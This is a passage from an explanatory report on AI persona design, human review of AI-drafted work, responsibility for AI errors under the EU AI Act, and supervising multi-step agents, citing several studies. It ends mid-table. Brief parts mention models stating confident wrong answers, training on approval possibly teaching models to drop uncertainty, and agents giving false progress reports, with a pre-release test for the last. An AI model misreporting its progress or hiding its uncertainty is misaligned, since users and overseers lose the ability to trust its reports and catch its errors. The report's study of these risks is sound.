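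## Choosing how the system presents itself

A refunds clerk may read the training notes once, but she reads the assistant's replies all day. If the notes limit it to refunds under £200 and it fluently drafts an answer to a legal threat, she may reasonably think the notes are out of date. A system's self-presentation is the way it describes itself and behaves in conversation. The designer of the refunds assistant has at least six choices to make about it:

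| Choice | Machine-like version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | "The order record shows no return." | "I checked the order and couldn't find a return." |
| Name and personality | "Refunds assistant", brief and factual | "Maya", friendly, with a portrait |
| Claims about ability | "Drafts decisions on refunds under £200." | "I can draft decisions on refunds under £200." |
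| Stated uncertainty | "Low confidence: two delivery dates conflict." | "I'm not sure, because I found two delivery dates." |
| Admission of limits | "No access to phone calls." | "I can't hear the phone calls, so please check the log." |
| Answer to "What are you?" | "An AI system that drafts refund decisions." | "I'm Maya, an AI that helps you with refunds." |

The two columns give the clerk nearly the same facts. A system can describe its abilities accurately or exaggerate them whether its persona is warm or curt, so the designer has to decide separately how human it should seem and what it should claim.

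### What developers publish

AI companies make many of these choices before a deployer does. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The version dated 27 October describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes Claude as a new kind of entity. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued against AI that seems conscious.

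| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Suleyman's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | October 2025, with later changes | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| How the system should appear | As a tool, usually called an "assistant" | As a collaborator and a new kind of entity | As a useful AI that does not seem to be a person |
| What it may claim about itself | Its limits and uncertainty, but not that it definitely has or lacks experience | That it is an AI, whenever someone sincerely asks, and that its nature is uncertain | That it is an AI, but not that it has feelings, suffers or wants independence |
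| Main reason | Users should be able to control and adapt it | It should not claim more certainty than the evidence supports | People who think it is conscious may grow attached to it or campaign for its rights |

OpenAI uses the word "tool" to emphasize users' control over the system more than the breadth of its abilities. The company wants users to be able to adapt the assistant to their needs, and it usually says "assistant" even for the more autonomous systems that others call agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules in September 2025 that compare an agent to a consultant working within a scope agreed with a client. Someone who had heard only the word "tool" might not expect the system to have that much independence.

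In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the February 2025 version of the spec assumes people are dealing only with tools. His objection has more force now that OpenAI's agents can shop. OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), introduce a wallet that lets a user's agent, called "your dot", pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises it. The payment screen makes this limit on the agent obvious, though the name "dot" doesn't suggest it.

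The three documents differ most about consciousness. Anthropic chose not to train Claude to confidently deny that it has moral status, because it did not think the evidence supported such a denial. Suleyman wants developers to leave out the signs that make a system seem conscious. Anthropic also writes that it does not treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence, since training shapes those reports. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is conscious therefore learns mostly about its developer's policy.

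The population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues suggests that belief in a chatbot's consciousness is a small worry for factual advice, but matters more for a product sold as a companion. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The rule applies even when the user sees the assistant as a companion.

Published rules are also weak evidence of how a product behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec itself that current models do not fully follow it. Many of the style rules are defaults that a business can override, but a business that doesn't write its own persona will get the one that comes with the model. *SpecEval* (2025) lists curiosity and open-mindedness among the traits Anthropic trains into its models, and empathy and "rational optimism"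 among those in OpenAI's rules.

### Human-like and machine-like cues

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) compared reading about a chatbot with talking to one. In the first experiment, 862 adults in Germany read a news-style article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. The article emphasised either benefits or risks, and described the chatbot in machine-like terms (precise and objective), human-like terms (empathetic and warm), or neither.

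Among people who read about risks, machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with text that used neither machine-like nor human-like wording. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the researchers' statistical model, machine-like wording raised trust only among people who read the article about risks, although their summary describes it as a reliable way to raise trust. Among people who read about benefits, an interaction of −0.48 cancelled the whole gain. The wording may have reassured worried readers, while those who had just read good news didn't need reassurance.

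In the second experiment, 868 people used a working chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human portrait and a warm manner, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and gave short, factual replies. Kai's users felt a stronger personal connection, by 0.54 points, but did not trust it more. Their trust was 0.15 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 points lower to 0.07 points higher. Kai and InfoBot got similar ratings for credibility and usefulness.

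Silva Luna and colleagues also report that Kai raised trust indirectly, by giving people a stronger sense of talking to someone. People with that sense tended to trust the chatbot more. A designer can't get this increase in isolation. If the sense of talking to someone added about a quarter of a point and overall trust did not rise, something else about Kai must have lowered trust by at least as much.

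The two experiments differed in subject as well as format, so they cannot show that conversation itself removed the advantage of machine-like cues. Data quality is another concern. The researchers' original rule would have excluded about three quarters of participants for giving the same answer to every question in more than one block, and they relaxed it before analysing the data. Some blocks had only three or four questions, so a participant could honestly give identical answers, but careless answers would tend to hide differences between the groups.

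#### Human-like design in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested human-like design on a larger and more varied group. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew they were talking to a language model. The researchers varied two things independently:

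- For appearance and delivery, the chatbot had either a local name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and a varying reply speed, or a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
- For social behaviour, it either showed warmth and asked personal follow-up questions, or kept to facts and the task.

People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least human-like one on a five-point scale, but they did not rate it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

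The researchers measured trust with a game, played for real rewards, in which people decided how many of 100 points to hand over to the AI. People handed over almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. A further test indicated that any difference was smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is good evidence that human-like design had little or no effect on trust in the game.

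Engagement did rise, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one place the paper describes the measure as the number of messages, and in another as their length. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, so people may simply have been matching the length of its replies.

The averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased engagement and people's stated trust. In Japan, people who used the chatbot with a human-like appearance but a factual manner said they trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, so these results don't establish a rule about Brazilians or Japanese people, but they do give companies a reason to test a chatbot's persona locally.

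Handing over points is also different from believing a fact. Neither this experiment nor the German ones measured whether people followed wrong answers.

### What more engagement can cost

A designer therefore has little reason to expect a human-like persona to make any one answer more persuasive, or a machine-like one to make people check answers more. A modest, factual assistant can earn about as much trust as a friendly one. People may use the friendly one more, and companies know that people want it. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of 1,100 people in ten countries wanted future AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used.

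More use can lead to more mistakes even if people trust each answer no more than before. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong and a clerk accepts 80% of those. If she asks 50 questions a week, she acts on four wrong answers. If a friendlier persona leads her to ask 75, she acts on six. She also gets more correct answers, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much those answers help and how much harm the errors do.

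The experiments covered only a few minutes of conversation, but attachment may take much longer to develop. One of the daily users interviewed by Beacock and colleagues, a musician early in her career, said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." She connected this with how the chatbot talked to her. One interview cannot establish the cause, but a deployer that gives a system a warm persona should reassess its effects after a few months, especially if people use the system for personal matters.

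### What a search bar or a chat window suggests

The interface, like the wording, suggests a role for the system. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor* (Liu, Ma and Yao, 2026), 345 MBA students imagined buying noise-cancelling headphones. Each saw one of three mock-ups offering the same products: a page of search results, an AI-written summary or a chatbot conversation. They then ticked the roles they thought the system played, and the researchers used a clustering program to sort them into three groups.

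Of the students who saw search results, 48% fell into the group that saw the system mainly as a tool and 17% into the group that saw it as an adviser. Of those who saw the conversation, about 21% fell into the tool group and 31% into the adviser group.

The group names overstate the contrast. In the "assistant" group, 78% had also ticked "tool", so for many people the chat window added the role of assistant without replacing that of tool. Students also rated the AI summary about as conversational as the chat, which suggests that removing the chat window may not make a system seem less conversational if it still answers in flowing prose. The experiment can't show how the layout affects reliance, because nobody could type a question or receive a wrong answer.

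The designer of the refunds assistant could use a form instead of a chat window. The form would show the order record, a draft decision and the evidence for it. A clerk couldn't paste a legal threat into it, so she wouldn't have to remember that the company never tested the assistant on legal threats. But she also couldn't ask a sensible question the designer hadn't foreseen. For a narrow job where errors are serious, the form seems the better choice.

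### Saying how sure the system is

Stating uncertainty affects reliance more directly than a name or portrait does. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

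Doubt expressed impersonally, as in "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects in the same direction, and they were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that first-person wording works better, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the two. But a designer who wants a machine-like voice should test both wordings before removing every "I".

Expressions of doubt help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the refunds assistant drafts 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and marks 25 as uncertain. The clerk checks only those 25:

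| | Doubt follows the errors | Doubt is random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the 25 she checks | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions among the 75 she accepts | 5 | 15 |
| Error rate in what she accepts | 6.7% | 20% |

Suppose a system gets 20% of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer checks only the quarter that it flags as doubtful. If the system tends to flag the decisions it gets wrong, she can find three quarters of the errors. If it flags decisions at random, 20% of the decisions she doesn't check will still be wrong. An assistant that adds "I may be wrong" to every reply doesn't help her choose which ones to check either.

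Developers can't assume that training will teach a model to express uncertainty when it should. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The people whose ratings were used in training also preferred text that didn't express uncertainty, so training on those ratings could teach models to leave it out. The models studied are long out of date, but a company that trains on approval still has an incentive to produce models that express less uncertainty.

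Caveats can also change without any action by the deployer. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". That is an improvement if the caveats were unnecessary. But if clerks have learned to check the assistant's answers whenever it hedges, the deployer needs to find out whether it still hedges on the answers that need checking.

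### Whether an accurate self-description is enough

An accurate self-description may help users judge how far to rely on a system, but the conversation itself also makes an impression, which can conflict with that description. OpenAI took a step toward accurate self-description in August 2026 by adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told people they were talking to an AI and instructed the AI not to pretend to be human. After about four minutes of chat, 90% of participants still rated it as intelligent and 75% as conscious, by choosing one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

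The second figure is surprisingly high, given how low ChatGPT's consciousness ratings were in Colombatto's survey. The scales and samples differed, and the question may have suggested the idea to people. When people explained in their own words what did or did not seem human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More people mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), the chatbot's understanding of their point of view (24%) and its response speed (22.5%), none of which is changed by a notice that says "I am an AI".

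Fluency can affect judgments of accuracy too. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's measured confidence. Changing the answers themselves therefore helped, and a general disclaimer doesn't do that.

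Users can also know about a limit in general without knowing which answers it affects. A German lawyer who used chatbots for translation told Beacock and colleagues that chatbots can present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. She already knew that chatbots make mistakes, so a disclaimer would have given her no new information.

A model's account of itself can also be wrong, because the model generates it in the same way as its other text. A progress indicator that read the actual state of the file would have been safer for the business owner whose investor presentation never arrived than asking the model. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that users may not know this. A line on the screen marking where the history available to the model begins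 would be more informative than the statement "I can make mistakes".

Appropriate reliance therefore requires both an accurate self-description and behavior that matches it. The system has to decline work outside its tested range and express doubt where its answers are weak. If the refunds assistant is presented as handling only refunds but confidently answers a question about employment law, the clerk learns that the description was false.

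### Checks for a draft persona

A designer can run these checks before release, using the same software and instructions that users will have:

1. List everything the persona says it can do, and compare the list with its permissions and test results. Delete any claim that lacks support.
2. Ask "What are you?" in at least 50 ways, including late in a long conversation, in each language the product supports, and as an upset customer. Every answer should make clear that it is an AI and what it is for.
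3. Give it 20 requests outside its tested range, some of them close to its real job. It should decline or pass them to a person, however easy they look.
4. Run it on cases with known answers and count how many wrong answers it marks as uncertain, and how many right ones. If the two rates are similar, the expressions of doubt are of no use to anyone.
5. Make a task fail halfway, for example by blocking access to a file, and ask how the work is going. A false report of progress is a reason to delay release.
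6. Give one group of users the draft persona and another a plain version, with identical decisions and evidence behind both. Compare switch rates, hold rates and the number of questions people ask.

Even if the persona identifies itself correctly in all 50 trials of the second check, its true failure rate could be nearly 6%, so a product with many vulnerable users needs far more trials.

The sixth check is the only one that measures reliance. If the friendly version gets better ratings but a lower hold rate, the deployer should use the plain version or change how the friendly one signals uncertainty. If both versions lead to equally good decisions, the deployer can let users choose between them.

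Like the reliance test, these checks need repeating after each supplier update, even one that changes only the tone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the company's own rules. Those tests can help a deployer choose a model, but they cannot show whether "Maya" will keep to refunds under £200.

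## Reviewing AI work and assigning responsibility for it

Some of an AI system's output will be wrong, and someone has to find the errors before they do harm. How thoroughly that person checks may depend on whose work she thinks it is. A manager who uses a spreadsheet knows that she is responsible for any mistakes in it, but when she approves a colleague's report, she can expect the colleague to have taken some care and to answer for mistakes. Companies that call an AI agent an employee may encourage managers to expect the same of the agent, even though it cannot be held responsible for its mistakes.

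### The experiment on "AI employees"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the label given to AI affects how well managers check its work. The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart. About a week later, 857 of those surveyed returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Some press accounts give a figure of 1,200, which overstates the size of the experiment.

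Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but three randomly assigned groups read different accounts of who had drafted them:

- **AI tool.** The participant had recently started using an AI tool and had used it to draft the documents.
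- **AI employee.** The author was ALEX-3, an AI system that had reported to the participant for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee.** The author was Alex, a recent hire who had also reported to the participant for six months and appeared on the chart.

These accounts differ in more than the label. The tool was new and the participant had operated it personally, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check an assistant less closely after six months, whatever its title, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "employee".

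After the review, participants said whether they wanted someone else to check the documents. When there was no penalty for saying yes, 97% of the AI tool group did. The researchers then asked again with tickets at stake. Anyone who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Anyone who declined kept the tickets they had. This time, 46% of the AI tool group requested another review. Participants also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders.

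The table shows how the results changed, in points out of 100, when the drafts came from the AI employee instead of the AI tool. The accuracy score (F1) combines the share of real errors that a person flagged with the share of their flags that were real errors.

| Outcome | All managers | AI not on the company's chart | AI on the company's chart | Level with the AI tool, AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
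| Accuracy score (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 | 44 |
| Share of errors caught | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 | 37 |
| Requests for another review, with tickets at stake | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 | 50 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 51 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 19 |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart. Their combined accuracy score fell by 16%, though people often describe this as a fall in errors caught. The share of errors they caught fell by 19%, from 37% to about 30%. The share of these managers who requested another review rose by 44%, from 50% to about 72%.

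These figures come from the March 2026 draft. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers the July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and also reports a fall of about 16%, limited to managers with AI on the chart. Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる* summarizes, in Japanese, a version with a slightly different subtitle. It reports a 17% fall for the same subgroup and no significant effect overall.

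#### How far to trust the result

Several summaries report a result for one subgroup of managers as if it held for managers in general. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) makes the same generalization and adds that people in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on that worry. In the survey, managers whose leaders call AI a teammate did worry more, but this is a correlation.

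The subgroup result is also less certain than the headlines suggest. If these managers returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, each group contained only about 60 of them. They were not randomly assigned to companies with AI on the chart, and they differed from the others in several ways. For example, 43% were manager-level rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues checked that company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but they report no such check for seniority. The difference between the two kinds of company in how responsibility shifted is significant only at the 10% level, while the differences in accuracy and in requests for review are significant at stricter levels.

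Bedard (2026) registered the three groups and the main outcomes of *AI Framing and Review Behavior* before the experiment began. The public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance.

Three of the March draft's four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI. The recommendation that companies redesign their workflows suits BCG's business. This is a reason to prefer the draft's tables to BCG's summary of them, but not to dismiss the data, especially as the draft openly reports that the label had no average effect.

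#### Whether the managers were passing the buck

Wiles told HCAMag that the managers who asked for another review were "just kind of kicking it down the road", but the tickets suggest that they may have known they had checked badly and sensibly asked for help. Asking paid off for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, and managers with AI on the chart caught only about 30% of ALEX-3's. Their requests also fitted the payoff rule better than those of similar managers who reviewed the tool's drafts. A company should want such requests, though it would save money if the first reviewer checked properly.

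HCAMag also reports that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. The March tables do not support this, because the average accuracy scores for the human's and the tool's drafts were almost identical.

For a company that depends on review, the label may matter less than how many errors everyone missed. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average. The time limit probably made reviewers miss more, but many reviewers at work are also rushed.

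### Who gets the blame

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass quotes a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question directs attention away from whoever gave Kevin the job and whoever approved the result.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested whether grammar alone can shift blame in this way. 122 students at the University of South Carolina read a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I. In the story, the model recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died.

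In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company did more of the acting. Students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were:

| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
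| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, but many students gave extreme ratings, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. In a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, the agent version increased blame on the AI among students with little experience, but not among those with more. This fits the idea that people who don't know how a system works are more likely to adopt whatever picture of it the wording suggests. The students' median self-rating for experience was 10 out of 100, so even the "experienced" ones may have known less than many office workers.

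In the model, the agent version also reduced blame on the company, more strongly among experienced students, but this finding is doubtful. The raw average blame on the company was slightly higher in the agent version, and the two coefficients have opposite signs, which suggests that the effect weakens with experience. The wording did not affect blame on the patients.

Both versions used the name "Dr. A.I." and ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have encouraged readers to blame the company regardless of the grammar. The students were also bystanders, whereas the managers were dividing responsibility for ALEX-3 drafts they had just reviewed themselves.

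People's feelings about blame do not determine who is legally liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But such a ruling does not establish which of the company's employees should have caught the error.

Many companies have not decided this either. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake* describes a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter said the employee who uses the AI should answer for a serious mistake, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the supplier, and about 10% were unsure. If the clerk, her manager and the risk team each think one of the others is responsible, each has a reason to check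 less.

### When a review pays for itself

Checking everything is not always the answer, because reviewers' time costs money. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger, which reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders and drafts a memo recommending payment or refusal. It cannot release a payment until a human manager signs. Whether the manager should check each memo before signing depends on four numbers:

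Expected saving = error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error

Suppose 4% of the memos contain an error, each unnoticed error costs the company $500, and the manager who reviews them catches 70% of errors. Reviewing a memo then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.70 × $500 = $14. If the review costs $10 of the manager's time, the company gains $4. At an error rate of 2%, the review saves only $7, so the company loses $3.

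A break-even point for each number shows how much an estimate can change before the decision does. The table assumes that the other three numbers stay the same:

| Input | Value in the example | A review stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | Below about 2.9% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | Below 50% |
| Loss per error | $500 | Below about $357 |
| Cost of a review | $10 | Above $14 |

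#### How a wrong conception changes the sum

A manager rarely knows these numbers, so her conception of the system can influence all four guesses.

A manager who has seen the agent untangle a difficult contract and regards it as generally intelligent may assume that it seldom makes mistakes on invoices. If she guesses an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%, she stops reviewing, and the company loses the $4 net benefit of reviewing each memo, or $40,000 on 10,000 memos. A manager who sees the agent as a crude program may overestimate its error rate after one embarrassing mistake. If she guesses 10% when the true rate is 1%, she pays $10 for each review and saves only $3.50 on average.

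**Share of errors caught.** Someone who thinks of the agent as a junior clerk may look for a clerk's mistakes, such as typing errors and missing pages, and overlook an invoice matched to the wrong order in a memo that is otherwise tidy and complete. If she catches only 41% of errors, like the average manager who reviewed the AI tool's drafts, the review saves $8.20, less than the $10 it costs. Improving the review, for example by having the software show the purchase order beside the memo, may be better than stopping it.

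**Loss per error.** One mistake can affect many documents, though someone who thinks of the system as a drafting tool may assume it affects only one. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, described a US retailer where an employee automated customer emails with AI. According to Entrepreneur, a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Teramind has an interest in such stories, but they illustrate a weakness of the calculation, which treats each error as a separate event. When one faulty instruction spoils every output, checking a few early ones is far more useful than the calculation implies. A reviewer with a 70% chance of noticing the fault in each output would find it within three outputs about 97% of the time, if the checks are independent.

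A manager who expects an AI agent to explain itself like a colleague may think that reading its memo is enough of a review. Reading the memo might take one minute, but checking the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details might take ten. She may also forget that passing the memo to a second reviewer costs money. Suppose two hurried reviewers cost $20 in total and each independently catches 40% of errors, while one careful reviewer costs $10 and catches 70%. Together, the hurried reviewers would catch 64% of errors, fewer than the careful reviewer, for twice the money.

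Even a manager who gets all four numbers right may make a bad decision for the company. In his model of uneven AI competence, Gans assumes that a worker who hands a task to AI saves herself effort while the organisation bears the losses from errors. She will therefore sometimes delegate when the organisation would prefer she didn't. The same reasoning applies to review. If the manager feels answerable for only half of any loss because Heath Ledger is responsible for the rest, a review that saves the company $14 seems to her to save $7. It still takes $10 worth of her effort, so she signs without checking.

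#### What the sum leaves out

The formula ignores false alarms. About 30% of what managers flagged as errors in the AI tool's drafts were not errors, and a reviewer who wrongly holds up a payment may annoy a supplier or incur a late fee. The company should subtract the cost of false alarms from the saving.

It also needs better evidence than managers' impressions. Even if it checks 500 memos thoroughly and finds 20 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.1%, a range that includes the break-even point of 2.9%. But a wrong decision costs little when the error rate is close to the break-even point. At an error rate of 2.6%, reviewing every memo would waste less than a dollar per memo.

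The formula leaves out some losses to people outside the company. Refusing a qualified person a job may cost the company nothing, so a company that counts only its own losses would have no reason to check the decision, which is part of the case for legal duties.

### What the EU AI Act assumes

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates most AI systems according to their "intended purpose". This is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Even in these fields, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", unless it profiles people.

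This approach fits the tool conception because it assumes that somebody can state in advance what a system is for. That is easy for software that ranks job applicants, but much harder for a chatbot sold as a writing assistant that will also rank applicants if an HR manager pastes in their CVs.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, and the final law defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

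Under the law, therefore, a model can be general, but the high-risk duties still depend on how it is used. A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. An HR department could do this without writing any software, by deciding to use its chatbot to rank applicants. Staff who think the chatbot can do anything are the least likely to notice that they have changed its purpose.

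#### Article 14 and the people who oversee

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

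The survey by Wiles and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. Among managers with AI on the organisation chart, 66% said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others. Yet the first group was the one whose accuracy fell when the draft came from an AI employee. The survey question did not test whether managers knew about automation bias, but the results show that a group can report being careful and still miss most of the errors. An organisation that wants to follow the purpose of Article 14 should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, because a warning does not show whether oversight works.

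The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

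An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders would probably not be high-risk, so its owner would have no duty under Article 14. The requirement to choose overseers with enough training and authority is still a good rule for the owner to adopt.

### A review arrangement with a named owner

The researchers who warn against "AI employees" and those who recommend treating agents more like staff agree that humans should remain responsible for agents' work. Fuller (2026) argues that companies should give agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, as they do with employees, while keeping humans responsible for oversight and risk. Wiles told HCAMag, "Every agent is owned by a person," and said that this person should answer for the agent's mistakes. Kropp explained to Rogelberg that hiring, firing and performance reviews can't hold software to account as they do a person.

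A company can therefore write its agent a job description without calling it a colleague. The description should name a human owner. For the invoice agent, it might look like this, with invented names and a measured error rate of 2%:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What may the system do? | Compare invoices with purchase orders and draft payment memos. It cannot release payments. |
| Who owns it? | Dana Ruiz, accounts payable manager. Tom Adeyemi takes over when she is away. |
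| Who reviews a memo? | The clerk who signs it. Her name goes on the payment record. |
| Which memos does she review? | Every memo where an error could cost more than $700, one in 20 of the rest, and the first 20 after any change to the system |
| What does she check? | The supplier, amount and bank details against the original records, before she reads the agent's recommendation |
| When may she ask for a second review? | Whenever she is unsure, but she has to write down which point she could not settle |
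| How does Ruiz know that the review works? | She adds 50 known errors each quarter and counts how many the clerks catch |
| Who can stop the system? | Any clerk. Only Ruiz can restart it. |

The $700 limit comes from the earlier formula. If the error rate is 2% and a $10 review catches 70% of errors, a review is worthwhile once an error would cost more than about $714. Large invoices may be more complicated, so Ruiz should measure their error rate separately. She can use the sample of smaller ones to check whether the overall rate has changed.

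The planted errors are necessary because real ones are too rare to measure the clerks' performance. A batch of 100 memos might contain only two. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way, but that is precise enough to reveal a team that misses most of them. Ruiz has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the clerks miss before the company pays.

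Under this arrangement, the clerk is responsible for making the checks on the list, and Ruiz is responsible for whether those checks, the agent's limits and the clerks' workload are adequate. If a clerk signs a memo without checking the bank details and the company pays the wrong supplier, the mistake is the clerk's, unless she had 200 memos to sign that morning, in which case it is Ruiz's.

Ruiz can accept that responsibility only if she has access to the agent's records, time to examine them, and the authority to narrow its permissions even when the finance director wants faster payments. Without these, the company would be arranging to blame her for problems she couldn't prevent. When Ruiz changes jobs, the agent should stop drafting memos until another person has agreed in writing to take responsibility for it.

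## Supervising systems that act over many steps

The invoice agent could only draft memos, so a clerk could catch an error before it cost money. Suppose the same company also buys an agent to chase customers who haven't paid. Every Monday Nina Patel, the credit controller, tells it to remind everyone whose invoice is overdue. The agent reads the sales ledger, looks for matching payments in the bank records, checks earlier emails, writes to the customers and notes in the ledger what it did. For 120 customers, that might take 600 actions.

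Patel sets the goal, as she would with any tool, but the agent chooses the steps, and some of them take effect before she sees them. She can correct a wrong note in the ledger, but she can't unsend a demand for money to a customer who paid last week. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the job. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a job of 60 actions has about a 45% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a job of 600 almost certainly will. Most of those mistakes may be harmless, so Patel needs a way to find the few that matter.

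### Four ways to supervise

| What the supervisor does | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Constant interruption, and attention that fades | Whether the actions add up to the right job |
| Approves a plan | Time before the work starts | Wrong details within a step, and departures from the plan |
| Watches and interrupts | Attention for as long as the agent runs | Anything that happens faster than she can react |
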